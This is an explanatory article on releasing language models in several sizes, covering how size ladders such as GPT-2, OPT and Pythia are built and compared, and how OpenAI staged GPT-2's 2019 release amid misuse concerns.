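# Releasing language models in several sizes: how size ladders are used to study capability and judge the risk of publication

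## What a ladder of model sizes is and what it is used for

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text by predicting what comes next. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and trained it in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and about 1.5 billion parameters (1,558 million, according to an OpenAI post). The four are much alike apart from size, and the larger ones write more coherent text. OpenAI published the smallest straight away and the rest over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared misuse of the larger models and wanted to learn from the smaller ones before deciding whether to release them.

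A size ladder is a set of models that differ mainly in size and that people compare with one another. Each size is called a rung. GPT-2 has four rungs, and its largest model is about twelve times the size of its smallest.

### The basic quantities

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps and a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its size is usually measured by the number of parameters, N. The model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training uses a large amount of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

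N and D together give a good estimate of the training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and working out how to correct the parameter afterwards takes about 4 more operations. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, report that every size of OPT, a family of models Meta published in 2022, was trained on 300 billion tokens. Training the largest, with 175 billion parameters, therefore took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. The smallest, with 125 million, took about 2.3 × 10²⁰. Because D is the same for both, compute rises in proportion to size, by a factor of 1,400.

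Loss measures how well the training worked. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The value of −ln p is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter every time has a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4, which is equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens.

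Size matters largely through its effect on loss. Xia and colleagues followed six OPT sizes through training and found that models with the same perplexity make similar predictions, whatever their size. On 74 multiple-choice tasks, perplexity also strongly predicted how well a model learned from a few examples in its prompt, regardless of size. A small model late in training can therefore behave like a large one early in training. That result comes mainly from one model family trained on one body of text, and loss is an average that can hide differences between skills. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that loss falls smoothly while particular skills can arrive suddenly, so a developer cannot tell from the loss curve which skill comes next.

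This first round of training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text and may well respond to a question with another question. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A common form, instruction tuning, teaches it to follow instructions. GPT-2 was a base model. Google DeepMind publishes its current open family, Gemma 4, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, and the scores on the *Gemma 4 31B* model card are for the instruction-tuned ones. Comparing a base model on one rung of a ladder with a fine-tuned model on the next mixes the effects of size and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also matters for risk, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can fine-tune it for purposes its developer would refuse.

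Who holds the parameters depends on the form of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options from fully closed to fully open. In the middle, a company keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The company can then monitor users, limit their use and cut them off. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters. The developer can no longer see how people use them or recall the copies, and users can remove the safety controls. In a fully open release, the developer also publishes the training data and the other components. A developer can also offer the same model both for download and as a hosted service. Alibaba offers the largest Qwen3.5 model for download and, as *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE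 performers* reports, sells a hosted version with built-in tools and room for longer inputs.

### Three uses of a ladder

GPT-2 is the standard example of staged release, in which a developer publishes in steps and uses the time between them to look for misuse and study possible harms. The steps can be different model sizes, as with GPT-2, or wider access to one model. Stability AI tried widening access in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, which it hosted before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted phase.

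Publishing models on separate dates is not enough to make a staged release, because releasing a smaller model after the largest one provides no advance warning about the largest. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* announcement opened that series with its largest open model, which has 397 billion parameters. Willison (2026) noted in *Inkling* that Thinking Machines Lab published the 975-billion-parameter Inkling in July 2026 while it was still testing the smaller Inkling-Small.

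The developer of a research suite, by contrast, publishes several sizes so that other people can study the effects of size, and therefore tries to keep everything else constant. Xia and colleagues chose OPT because all its sizes share the same training data and the same way of cutting text into tokens. Liu and colleagues also needed checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, to record when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each of 91 small tasks. They used three sizes of Pythia, a suite from the research group EleutherAI, and three of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, along with models from other open families. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late, and the order was much the same from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.81.

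The third use is prediction. A developer trains small models, fits a curve to their results and extends the curve to a larger model, ideally before paying to train it. Developers usually predict loss, but the method also works for other quantities. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) fitted curves to the smaller models of a family and forecast the error of a monitoring tool on the next larger one. Their forecasts were within 0.02 of the measured value in 72% of cases, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

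A ladder that suits one of these uses can be poorly suited to another. GPT-2 worked as a staged release but makes a weak research suite because OpenAI did not release its training data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the first release as "sans datasets", and the catalogue page for Microsoft Azure's *gpt2-large* still lists the 40 gigabytes of web text used to train the models as unreleased. Outsiders can compare the four models' outputs, but if the largest gets a fact right that the smallest gets wrong, they cannot look up how often that fact occurred in the training data. Nor can they train a fifth model on the same text.

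OPT has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. All of its models were trained on 300 billion tokens, which allows a clean comparison between sizes but is a poor basis for forecasts. The smallest model was trained on 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest on fewer than two. Because the finished models were all trained on the same amount of text, they provide no evidence about the effect of using more, which a developer needs when planning to train the next model on several trillion tokens.

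Small experimental ladders are of little use for a staged release. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) compares models at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion parameters, which are sensible sizes for studying how models cope with repeated training data. The largest is not much smaller than the GPT-2 model that OpenAI held back in 2019. But people can now download models several hundred times larger, so publishing a model of that size first and watching for misuse would teach a developer almost nothing about releasing a large one.

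### Why size is no longer one number

The parameter count N is a single figure for dense models such as GPT-2 and OPT, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large open models of 2026 are instead mixture-of-experts models. They contain many interchangeable blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. According to the model card for Thinking Machines' *Inkling-NVFP4*, Inkling's router picks 6 of 256 experts, and 2 further experts are used for every token. Inkling has 975 billion parameters in total and 41 billion active ones, or about 4.2% by Raschka's calculation.

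The active parameter count determines the arithmetic per token, so it is the N in the compute formula. Inkling trained on 45 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Using the total count by mistake would give 2.6 × 10²⁶, about 24 times too much. The total count determines how much memory the model needs, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) puts the requirement at 2 terabytes for the full-precision version and 600 gigabytes for a compressed one, far beyond any home computer. The total count is therefore the better guide to who could run a downloaded model.

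Neither count says reliably how capable the model is. Gemma 4 allows a rough check, because the family mixes both designs. Its 26B-A4B model has about 25 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active ("A" for active). *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) pairs it with the dense E4B, which does about the same amount of work per token, and expects the two to run at nearly the same speed. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the scores on Google DeepMind's model card are far apart:

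| Gemma 4 model | Parameters at work per token | Total parameters | MMLU-Pro | Tau2 (tool use, average of three tests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4B | 4.5B | 8B | 69.4% | 42.2% |
| 12B | 12B | 12B | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| 26B-A4B | 3.8B | 25.2B | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| 31B | 30.7B | 30.7B | 85.2% | 76.9% |

The mixture model performs much better than E4B, the model closest to it in active parameters. Its total parameter count places it just below the 31B model, which roughly matches its exam result but not its tool-use result, where the 12B model scores slightly higher. The Gemma models also differ in other parts of their design, so the comparison is not clean, but it is enough to show that a mixture model's place on a ladder depends on the test.

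An experimenter can also vary the total number of parameters while keeping the number used per token fixed. The 80-million rung in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* consists of eleven models that each use about 82 million parameters per token, with totals ranging from 82 million to 765 million.

The "E" in E4B stands for "effective", which is another way of counting parameters. The model has 8 billion parameters, but a large share of them sit in tables that hold an entry for each token at each layer. Google DeepMind leaves these tables out of the headline figure of 4.5 billion because the model looks up only the row it needs.

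Even an agreed count can mislead, because small models often learn from large ones. In a method known as distillation, a developer trains a small model on answers written by a larger one, and Hugging Face recommends Inkling as a teacher for this. Developers also use data from other companies' models. Thinking Machines used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the last phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Part of the ability of a model trained this way comes from computation that its own N and D leave out. A small model with a large teacher is therefore weaker evidence of what a model of its size could achieve alone. It also cannot exist until its teacher does, which complicates any plan to publish the smallest models first.

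Better training methods also change what a model of a given size can do from year to year. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) claims that the smallest Gemma 4 model, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model. This claim should be discounted somewhat, because the new model reasons at length before it answers while the old one, as listed on the model card, does not, and the old one still scores higher on MMLU-Pro (67.6% to 60.0%). On competition mathematics, however, the small model leads by 37.5% to 20.8%. A rule that treated every model below a fixed number of parameters as harmless would therefore become less reliable as training methods improved.

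Companies do not publish parameter counts for many of the strongest models. Google DeepMind's report reproduces a public ranking from June 2026 in which people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. It gives the size of every open model listed, up to 1.6 trillion total parameters for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but shows only dashes for Claude Fable 5, the closed Anthropic model in first place. Outsiders can sometimes work out undisclosed sizes. Solaiman recounts that EleutherAI's testing software was used to determine the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API. This requires a family whose sizes someone has already described, and OpenAI had listed GPT-3's in a paper.

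### Ladders from 2019 to 2026

The table lists the families that come up most often in work on size. M stands for million and B for billion.

| Family and developer | Year | Sizes | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, OpenAI | 2019 | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B | Staged release |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | 2020 | 125M, 350M, 760M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 175B | OpenAI's own study of size; outside access by API |
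| OPT, Meta | 2022 | 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B, 6.7B, 13B, 30B, 66B, 175B | Research suite |
| Pythia, EleutherAI | 2023 | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | Research suite |
| Llama, Meta | 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | Choice of model for different computing budgets |
| OLMo 2, Allen Institute for AI | 2024–2025 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Research suite |
| Gemma 4, Google DeepMind | 2026 | E2B, E4B, 12B, 26B-A4B, 31B | Choice of model for phones, laptops and servers |

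Llama and Gemma 4 are product ranges whose sizes follow the hardware that people own, and they fit none of the three uses. Google DeepMind had no reason to keep the designs alike across the Gemma 4 sizes. The 12B model processes images and sound without the separate components that other sizes use, and the 31B model does not handle sound at all. Researchers still treat such families as ladders, often because nothing else reaches current levels of ability. Wu and Wei, for example, used Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 alongside OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2.

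## How OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019

OpenAI had already trained all four GPT-2 models when it put the first online on 14 February 2019. The last followed on 5 November.

| Release | Size as first given | Corrected size | What OpenAI published | What it still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117M | 124M | The smallest model, code for generating text, a technical paper | The three larger models, the training code, the training data |
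| May | 345M | 355M | The second model and a large set of outputs from all four | The two larger models (except to partners), the training data |
| August | 762M | 774M | The third model, a template for model-sharing agreements, a report on the release | The largest model (except to partners), the training data |
| November | 1,542M | 1,558M | The largest model, a detector for its text, an updated report | The training data |

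The two columns of sizes describe the same models. OpenAI explains in the notes to its code repository, *gpt-2*, that its original counts were wrong. The old labels still appear in some places, including the file names of the outputs published in May, so a paper about "GPT-2 345M" and a paper about "GPT-2 355M" are about the same model. The correction raises the count by about 6% for the smallest model and 1% for the largest.

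### February: the smallest model and the feared misuses

*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's February 2019 announcement, reported that the largest model could write text that stayed coherent for a page or more, though users usually needed several tries. On subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. On technical subjects the model could do badly, and it made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

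What worried OpenAI was how easily people might steer such a model. It gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which a user could ask for a review with a chosen star rating in a chosen product category. It listed four misuses that it could foresee:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- producing abusive or fake social media posts automatically
- producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into handing over passwords or money

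People already did all of these by hand. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-2, along with similar advances in synthetic images, audio and video, would make them cheaper.

OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results, but argued that withholding the larger models would initially limit how many organisations did so and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

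GPT-2 is the best-known example of a staged release, but OpenAI began it in February without publishing a plan or schedule for the larger models. It promised only to discuss its strategy publicly again in six months, and it first used the term "staged release" in the May update. The Decoder's April 2026 retrospective, *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, therefore treats May as a revision of the original position.

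### Who might misuse GPT-2, and what OpenAI saw them do

OpenAI published a report on the release in August and updated it in November. In it, Solaiman and colleagues divided people who might misuse the model into three classes by skill and resources.

The first class has few skills and little money, and may act out of ideology or curiosity. These people use whatever someone else has built. The report's example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users who wrote to it. Internet trolls taught it to post offensive messages. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, so trolls could not corrupt it in that way, but they could still give it prompts designed to draw out offensive text.

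Actors in the second class can program moderately well and build a product, such as a spam bot or a fake news generator. Soon after the first release, outsiders built and shared programs that connected GPT-2 to the discussion platforms Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues thought these tools had high potential for misuse because malicious groups organise on the same platforms. But they judged the immediate risk small, since turning a tool into a working operation takes time.

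The third class, which security specialists call advanced persistent threats, consists of skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often backed by a state. The report describes them as the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to fighting them and looked to governments and specialist companies to track them.

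Withholding the weights probably matters most for the second of these classes, whose members could build on a published model but might struggle to train one of that size. A state-backed group could pay to train its own. The first class mostly has to wait until somebody offers a finished tool.

To look for misuse of GPT-2, OpenAI monitored the kinds of public online communities where people coordinate disinformation and harassment. It found no direct misuse of the model and no clear sharing of malicious code, but it did find people discussing misuse, including a handful of explicit plans. The discussion had declined by mid-May. Those taking part showed little understanding of machine learning, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed their interest to the press coverage in February.

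This is useful evidence about the first two classes, whose members often talk in public, but it is very little evidence about the third, as the report acknowledges. Its authors knew that several governments were experimenting with GPT-2 and other language models. The later discussion of what waiting achieves covers how much weight to give a finding of "no misuse seen".

### May: the second model and a dataset of outputs

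In May OpenAI said it would combine staged release with partnership-based sharing, which would give selected researchers early access to the unreleased models. It published the 355-million-parameter model and began sharing the two larger models with partners in AI and security.

OpenAI's case for publishing the second model compared it with the models on either side. The company thought that the misuse risk was higher than for the smallest model but substantially lower than for the largest, which produced coherent text more easily. It also believed that many other groups could already train something similar. It listed these considerations:

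- how easily different kinds of user could get coherent text from each size
- how much of the work a human still had to do
- how likely others were to replicate and publish the model, and how soon
- evidence of actual use, together with experts' inferences about use that nobody could observe
- demonstrations such as the review generator
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
- advice from experts and from people the release might affect

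The list is sensible, but OpenAI did not say how much weight it gave each item and admitted that it was uncertain about some of them. The items can also conflict. A model that easily produces coherent text is more attractive to both novelists and spammers, and the list provides no way to decide whose use should matter more. An outsider could therefore have weighed the same seven considerations and reached a different decision.

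OpenAI also released text generated by all four models, including the two it was withholding. The main part of the dataset has 500,000 samples from each model, or 2 million in total. For half of each model's samples, the program drew each token from all possible tokens, and for the other half it chose only among the 40 most likely. OpenAI added 250,000 documents from its own collection of web text so that researchers could compare human and machine writing. It also released a separate set of Amazon reviews written by a fine-tuned version of the largest model.

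Anyone could use this dataset to study the biases in the largest model's writing, or to train a program to detect that writing, six months before the model itself became available. But researchers could not choose their own prompts or fine-tune the model to see what else it could do. Both required the weights, which OpenAI was then sharing only with its partners.

### August: the third model

By August outsiders were using the published models. Adam King had built a website, TalkToTransformer, where anyone could try them, and Deep TabNine used GPT-2 to complete computer code. But research found that readers considered GPT-2's articles almost as credible as real ones, and that detectors made too many mistakes to be relied on alone. OpenAI wrote that the findings on credibility made it generally more cautious about releasing language models.

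OpenAI then released the 774-million-parameter model anyway. In its August announcement, it did not explain in detail why the evidence supported this. The most favourable finding was that OpenAI knew of no public release of a full-size GPT-2, although more than five groups had told it that they had replicated the model. The chip company Nvidia had also trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI took the lack of a public release as a sign that coordination between laboratories was difficult but possible.

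OpenAI also announced that it planned to publish the largest model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model changed its mind. This was the closest OpenAI came to a stopping rule, but it didn't specify in advance which findings, or how much misuse, would halt the release.

### The four partners and the Middlebury study

By this point four research organisations were studying both the newly released model and the unreleased one:

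| Partner | Question |
|---|---|
| Cornell University | How susceptible are people to disinformation written by language models? |
| Middlebury Institute of International Studies, Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism | How could terrorists and extremists misuse GPT-2? |
| University of Oregon | What biases does GPT-2 have, and what tests can reveal them? |
| University of Texas at Austin | Can statistical methods still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, and does a detector trained on one model work on another? |

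OpenAI shared the models under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use. In August it published a version of the agreement as a template, so that other laboratories would not have to start from scratch. Solaiman and colleagues report that the agreements still required detailed discussion and negotiation, and they concluded from the experience that no standard way of sharing a model would suit every case.

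As OpenAI's partners, the Middlebury researchers had GPT-2's weights and could fine-tune the model, which they could not have done with only a file of samples. They trained it on material from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the fine-tuned models could generate synthetic propaganda for each. Testing only the original model would therefore miss some of what people could make it do after downloading it. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on the resulting text, but the researchers thought the detectors could still give experts reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating propaganda by machine.

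The study showed that specialists could produce propaganda with GPT-2, but it did not find extremist groups using the model, and OpenAI's summary does not compare the sizes. OpenAI needed that comparison to decide whether to release the largest model, because anyone could already fine-tune the three smaller ones. There would have been a reason to hold the largest back if it had made much better propaganda than the 774-million-parameter model, but if the two had performed alike, the danger would have been real but already largely public.

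### November: the largest model

ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the final step, on 5 November. By then OpenAI had the Middlebury result and a Cornell survey in which people found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter model's. This small difference made the company more inclined to publish. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat and that determined actors could replicate a model without waiting for its release.

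OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing the largest model. First, it wanted to help people detect GPT-2's output, so it published its own detector with the model. The detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use on its own, and it noted that publishing the detector would also help people evade it. Second, OpenAI wanted to give the field a complete example of a staged release, even though other developers had released larger models since August and holding this one back protected less than before.

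The Cornell argument relies on the small difference between the largest model and the one OpenAI had published eleven weeks earlier. This is a weak basis for a decision on any size ladder, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can release a long series without ever seeing a large increase, even if the total increase is large. Wanting to complete the test case is an even weaker reason, since it would apply equally to a model that was dangerous to release.

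After releasing GPT-2, OpenAI published no open-weight language model for more than five years. In *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, Lambert described the open-weight model OpenAI was preparing in 2025 as its first since GPT-2.

### What other developers did with their own models

Nothing obliged other laboratories to follow OpenAI, and for some months several of them did much the same.

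The closest parallel was GROVER, a model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that generates and detects fake news. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest, Grover-Mega, to researchers who applied for it. Rowan Zellers, one of its developers, explained the decision in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient in July 2019. By then more than 30 research teams had the largest model, compared with the four partners OpenAI named in August.

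Zellers argued that the best generator of fake articles was also the best starting point for a detector, so people working on defences needed its weights. He thought releasing Grover carried limited danger because it could not yet write news of human quality, and a propagandist would have to direct it closely to keep the text on message. Training the largest version also cost only $35,000, so a serious adversary could afford to train something bigger. This last point supports release only if serious adversaries are the main concern, since a small group of spammers might not have $35,000 or the skill to spend it well.

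Hugging Face, then best known for its language-model software, released a conversational demonstration based on GPT-2 in May. It discussed the ethics of the release and decided not to publish its large version of the model. In August, the Israeli company AI21 Labs released a text generator called HAIM. It published only a version with 345 million parameters, saying that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21 was treating the size that others had already published as a kind of accepted limit. OpenAI exceeded that limit the same month by releasing the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

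In September, two months before OpenAI released the largest GPT-2, Salesforce published CTRL in full. CTRL let users specify the style or subject of the text and had about 1.6 billion parameters, slightly more than the largest GPT-2. Before the release, Salesforce consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of companies, universities and campaign groups. It also attached a code of conduct to the download and planned to monitor how people used the model. These precautions could influence only users who meant well. Salesforce's decision also shows that one company can achieve little by staging its releases if a competitor publishes a similar model.

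### Objections to the publicity and to researchers' limited access

The way OpenAI announced GPT-2 irritated many researchers. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained of a "puffy press release" in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He considered the model useful but ordinary research that the claim of danger had turned into a sensation. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* described how OpenAI had briefed selected journalists under embargo. The Next Web regarded this as normal practice, but it led to a burst of stories on the same day about an AI too dangerous to release. The Next Web thought an accurate headline would have said that OpenAI had improved a text generator.

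The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one of the headlines about GPT-2 "overwrought", but she found the model's text astoundingly humanlike and thought it far beyond an earlier text-generating program she knew.

OpenAI argued in its defence that the field needed to discuss this in public. Biotechnology and computer security had long debated what to publish when research could be misused, and OpenAI hoped GPT-2 would give AI researchers a case to debate. Jack Clark, its policy director, made a similar point to the US Congress in June 2019, when he presented staged release as a prototype for responsible norms. The defence is reasonable up to a point, and the debate did take place, but OpenAI's own monitoring later linked discussion of misuse on public forums to the press attention. The warning had therefore also brought GPT-2 to the notice of some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

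The objection about access had more practical consequences. Zellers pointed out that OpenAI had demonstrated its most capable model to journalists, while researchers working on defences against disinformation initially had only a much weaker one. Hugh Zhang, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, asked the company to publish the full model and accused it of abandoning its commitment to open source. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post from the teaching organisation fast.ai, set out the case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not claim to know the right answer. It agreed that judging malicious uses needed people from several disciplines.

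In May, OpenAI widened access to the largest GPT-2 model by sharing its weights with partners and releasing its outputs to everyone else. Researchers outside the four partner organisations who wanted to fine-tune the model still had to wait until November or build their own.

Some outsiders supported OpenAI. In March, Eric Zelikman argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that researchers had to consider how people would use and misuse the models they released. He also rejected the comparison with Photoshop that people had used to suggest that society adapts to convincing fakes. He wrote that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media.

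### What the authors said was missing

Solaiman and colleagues closed their report with three things that AI developers lacked.

First, they wanted a principled way to weigh the benefits of publishing against the harms. They had found this difficult before a release, when most of the evidence did not yet exist, and they called the need for a framework urgent. They also wanted people from outside AI to take part in the analysis when a system would affect society more widely. OpenAI had begun a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI in June.

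The second was infrastructure for sharing the work of risk analysis. Negotiating a separate agreement with every partner is slow, so the authors suggested that an organisation could vet researchers once and then give them access to several models on the same terms, as some holders of genetic data do. Adding partners would allow more analysis but increase the risk of a leak. The authors also worried that private sharing could disadvantage researchers without the computing power to train their own models.

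Another difficulty is deciding who should choose the partners. OpenAI picked its own, and Zellers admitted that his team had written its access rules unilaterally. A partner chosen by the developer may hesitate to publish bad news for fear of losing access to the next model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access. Zellers had suggested a more open process in 2019, in which researchers would study the code of a smaller model and reviewers would vote on whether to publish the trained weights.

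Finally, the authors asked for channels of communication between laboratories. Research groups usually keep their results private until publication, so a developer deciding whether to release a model may not know that a competitor is about to publish a similar one. OpenAI had such conversations in 2019, including with the groups that had replicated GPT-2, but found them hard because they required talking candidly about unpublished systems and it was often unclear whom to contact.

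## Building a ladder whose sizes can be compared

OpenAI decided whether to release each GPT-2 model partly by comparing it with the next smaller one. Such a comparison shows the effect of size only if little else differs between the two models. Any choice made in building a ladder can introduce another difference, which readers may mistake for an effect of size.

EleutherAI designed the Pythia models so that different sizes could be compared. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The team put consistency between the models ahead of getting the best result from each. For example, every size runs two parts of each layer in parallel, although earlier work had found that this hurt models below about 6 billion parameters. The Pythia models still performed about as well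 as OPT models of the same size.

| Model | Parameters outside the token tables | Layers | Width | Peak learning rate | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19M | 6 | 512 | 0.001 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 85M | 12 | 768 | 0.0006 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 302M | 24 | 1,024 | 0.0003 | 730 |
| 1.0B | 806M | 16 | 2,048 | 0.0003 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 1.2B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.0002 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 2.5B | 32 | 2,560 | 0.00016 | 110 |
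| 6.9B | 6.4B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.00012 | 43 |
| 12B | 11.3B | 36 | 5,120 | 0.00012 | 25 |

The last column divides Pythia's fixed budget of 299.9 billion training tokens by each model's total parameter count.

### Range, spacing and shape

A ladder needs a wide range of sizes because the effect of size can change along it. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested how well Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between each model's internal representations of the word in two sentences, then checked how much of the variation in human judgements this distance explained. The figure rose from 15% for a 14-million-parameter model (a later addition to the suite) to 52% at 410 million, but only to about 57% at 12 billion.

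On average, a tenfold increase in size added 0.16, but the gain was roughly 0.25 per tenfold increase below 410 million parameters and only 0.03 above it. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models alone would have greatly overestimated the larger ones.

Adding a small model to a ladder takes little compute. The 70-million-parameter model took 510 hours of processor time, while the 12-billion-parameter one took 72,300, more than half the total for all eight sizes. A developer deciding about its next release would most like to have closely spaced sizes at the top of the ladder, where each added model takes the most compute.

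The size of each step depends on which parameters one counts. The tables that turn tokens into numbers and back hold almost three quarters of the parameters in the smallest Pythia model, but about 5% in the largest. From the 70-million to the 160-million model, total parameters grow by a factor of 2.3, while those outside the tables grow by a factor of 4.5. Across the whole ladder, the factors are about 170 and 600. Biderman and colleagues name the models by total parameters but recommend the count outside the tables for most analyses. They renamed the models in January 2023, so early work on "Pythia 350M" concerns the model now labelled 410M.

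A developer can make a model larger by adding layers (depth) or by using more numbers to represent each token inside a layer (width). For Pythia, the parameter count outside the tables is very close to:

12 × layers × width²

Doubling a model's width quadruples its parameter count, while doubling its depth doubles it. Between the 410M and 1.0B models, the width doubles but the number of layers falls from 24 to 16, which gives 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7 times as many parameters. Because the larger model is shallower, its shape might explain a poor result on a task that needs many steps in sequence. A researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the 410M and 1.4B models, which both have 24 layers and differ mainly in width.

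### Tokenizer, text and order

The tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens, and if it changes between rungs, their average losses per token can't be compared. Suppose one model has an average loss of 2.0 on a passage that its tokenizer cuts into 100 tokens, and another has an average loss of 2.5 on the same passage cut into 80 tokens. Both losses total 200, so the models predict the passage equally well, even though the first average is lower. Researchers who have to compare models with different tokenizers can use the total loss over whole words or passages. All Pythia sizes share one tokenizer.

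The models also share their training text, the Pile, a large public collection of English documents. If EleutherAI had given the larger models more or better text, a reader could not tell whether they performed better because of their size or because of the text. EleutherAI trained a second set of all eight sizes on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed, so that researchers could study the effect of repetition separately. It found no clear benefit from removing the near-duplicates.

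If the order is kept the same as well, every size has processed the same documents at any given step. This allowed Biderman and colleagues to count how often each number had appeared in the training text before a checkpoint and compare that with the models' accuracy at multiplication. With four worked examples in the prompt, the fully trained models did better on problems containing the most common tenth of numbers than on those containing the rarest tenth. The gap was 9 points for the 160M model, 13 for the 1.0B model, 66 for the 2.8B model and 76 for the 12B model. The two smaller models seldom got the answers right with either common or rare numbers, so their small gaps don't show that they cope well with rare ones.

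Knowing the order of the training data also lets researchers rerun part of the training with one thing changed. The same team repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training for four of the sizes, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. This reduced bias at all four sizes on a test of occupational stereotypes, and reversed it at 6.9 billion parameters. If the order had also changed, the team could not have been confident that the pronouns were responsible. Researchers have used the same records to study memorisation, which the later discussion of risk covers.

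### The same number of tokens or the same ratio

Pythia's largest model trained on 25 tokens per parameter and its smallest on about 4,300. A developer could instead keep this ratio constant to study different questions.

Fixing the number of tokens shows what a larger model learns from the same text, which is usually what a scientist studying size wants to know. A developer forecasting its next model needs to know the effect of enlarging the whole training run, with more text for the larger model, and a ladder can show this by fixing the ratio of tokens to parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 70M model would train on 1.4 billion tokens and the 12B model on 240 billion. Compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so the largest model would use about 29,000 times as much compute as the smallest, compared with 170 times in the real Pythia.

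The choice also affects how large the gap between sizes appears. Pythia's smallest model was trained on over 200 times as much text as the 20-to-1 ratio would give it. The extra training might narrow the gap, but small models can also get worse if trained for too long. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) followed five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000 at every size except the largest, with the biggest drops in the smallest models.

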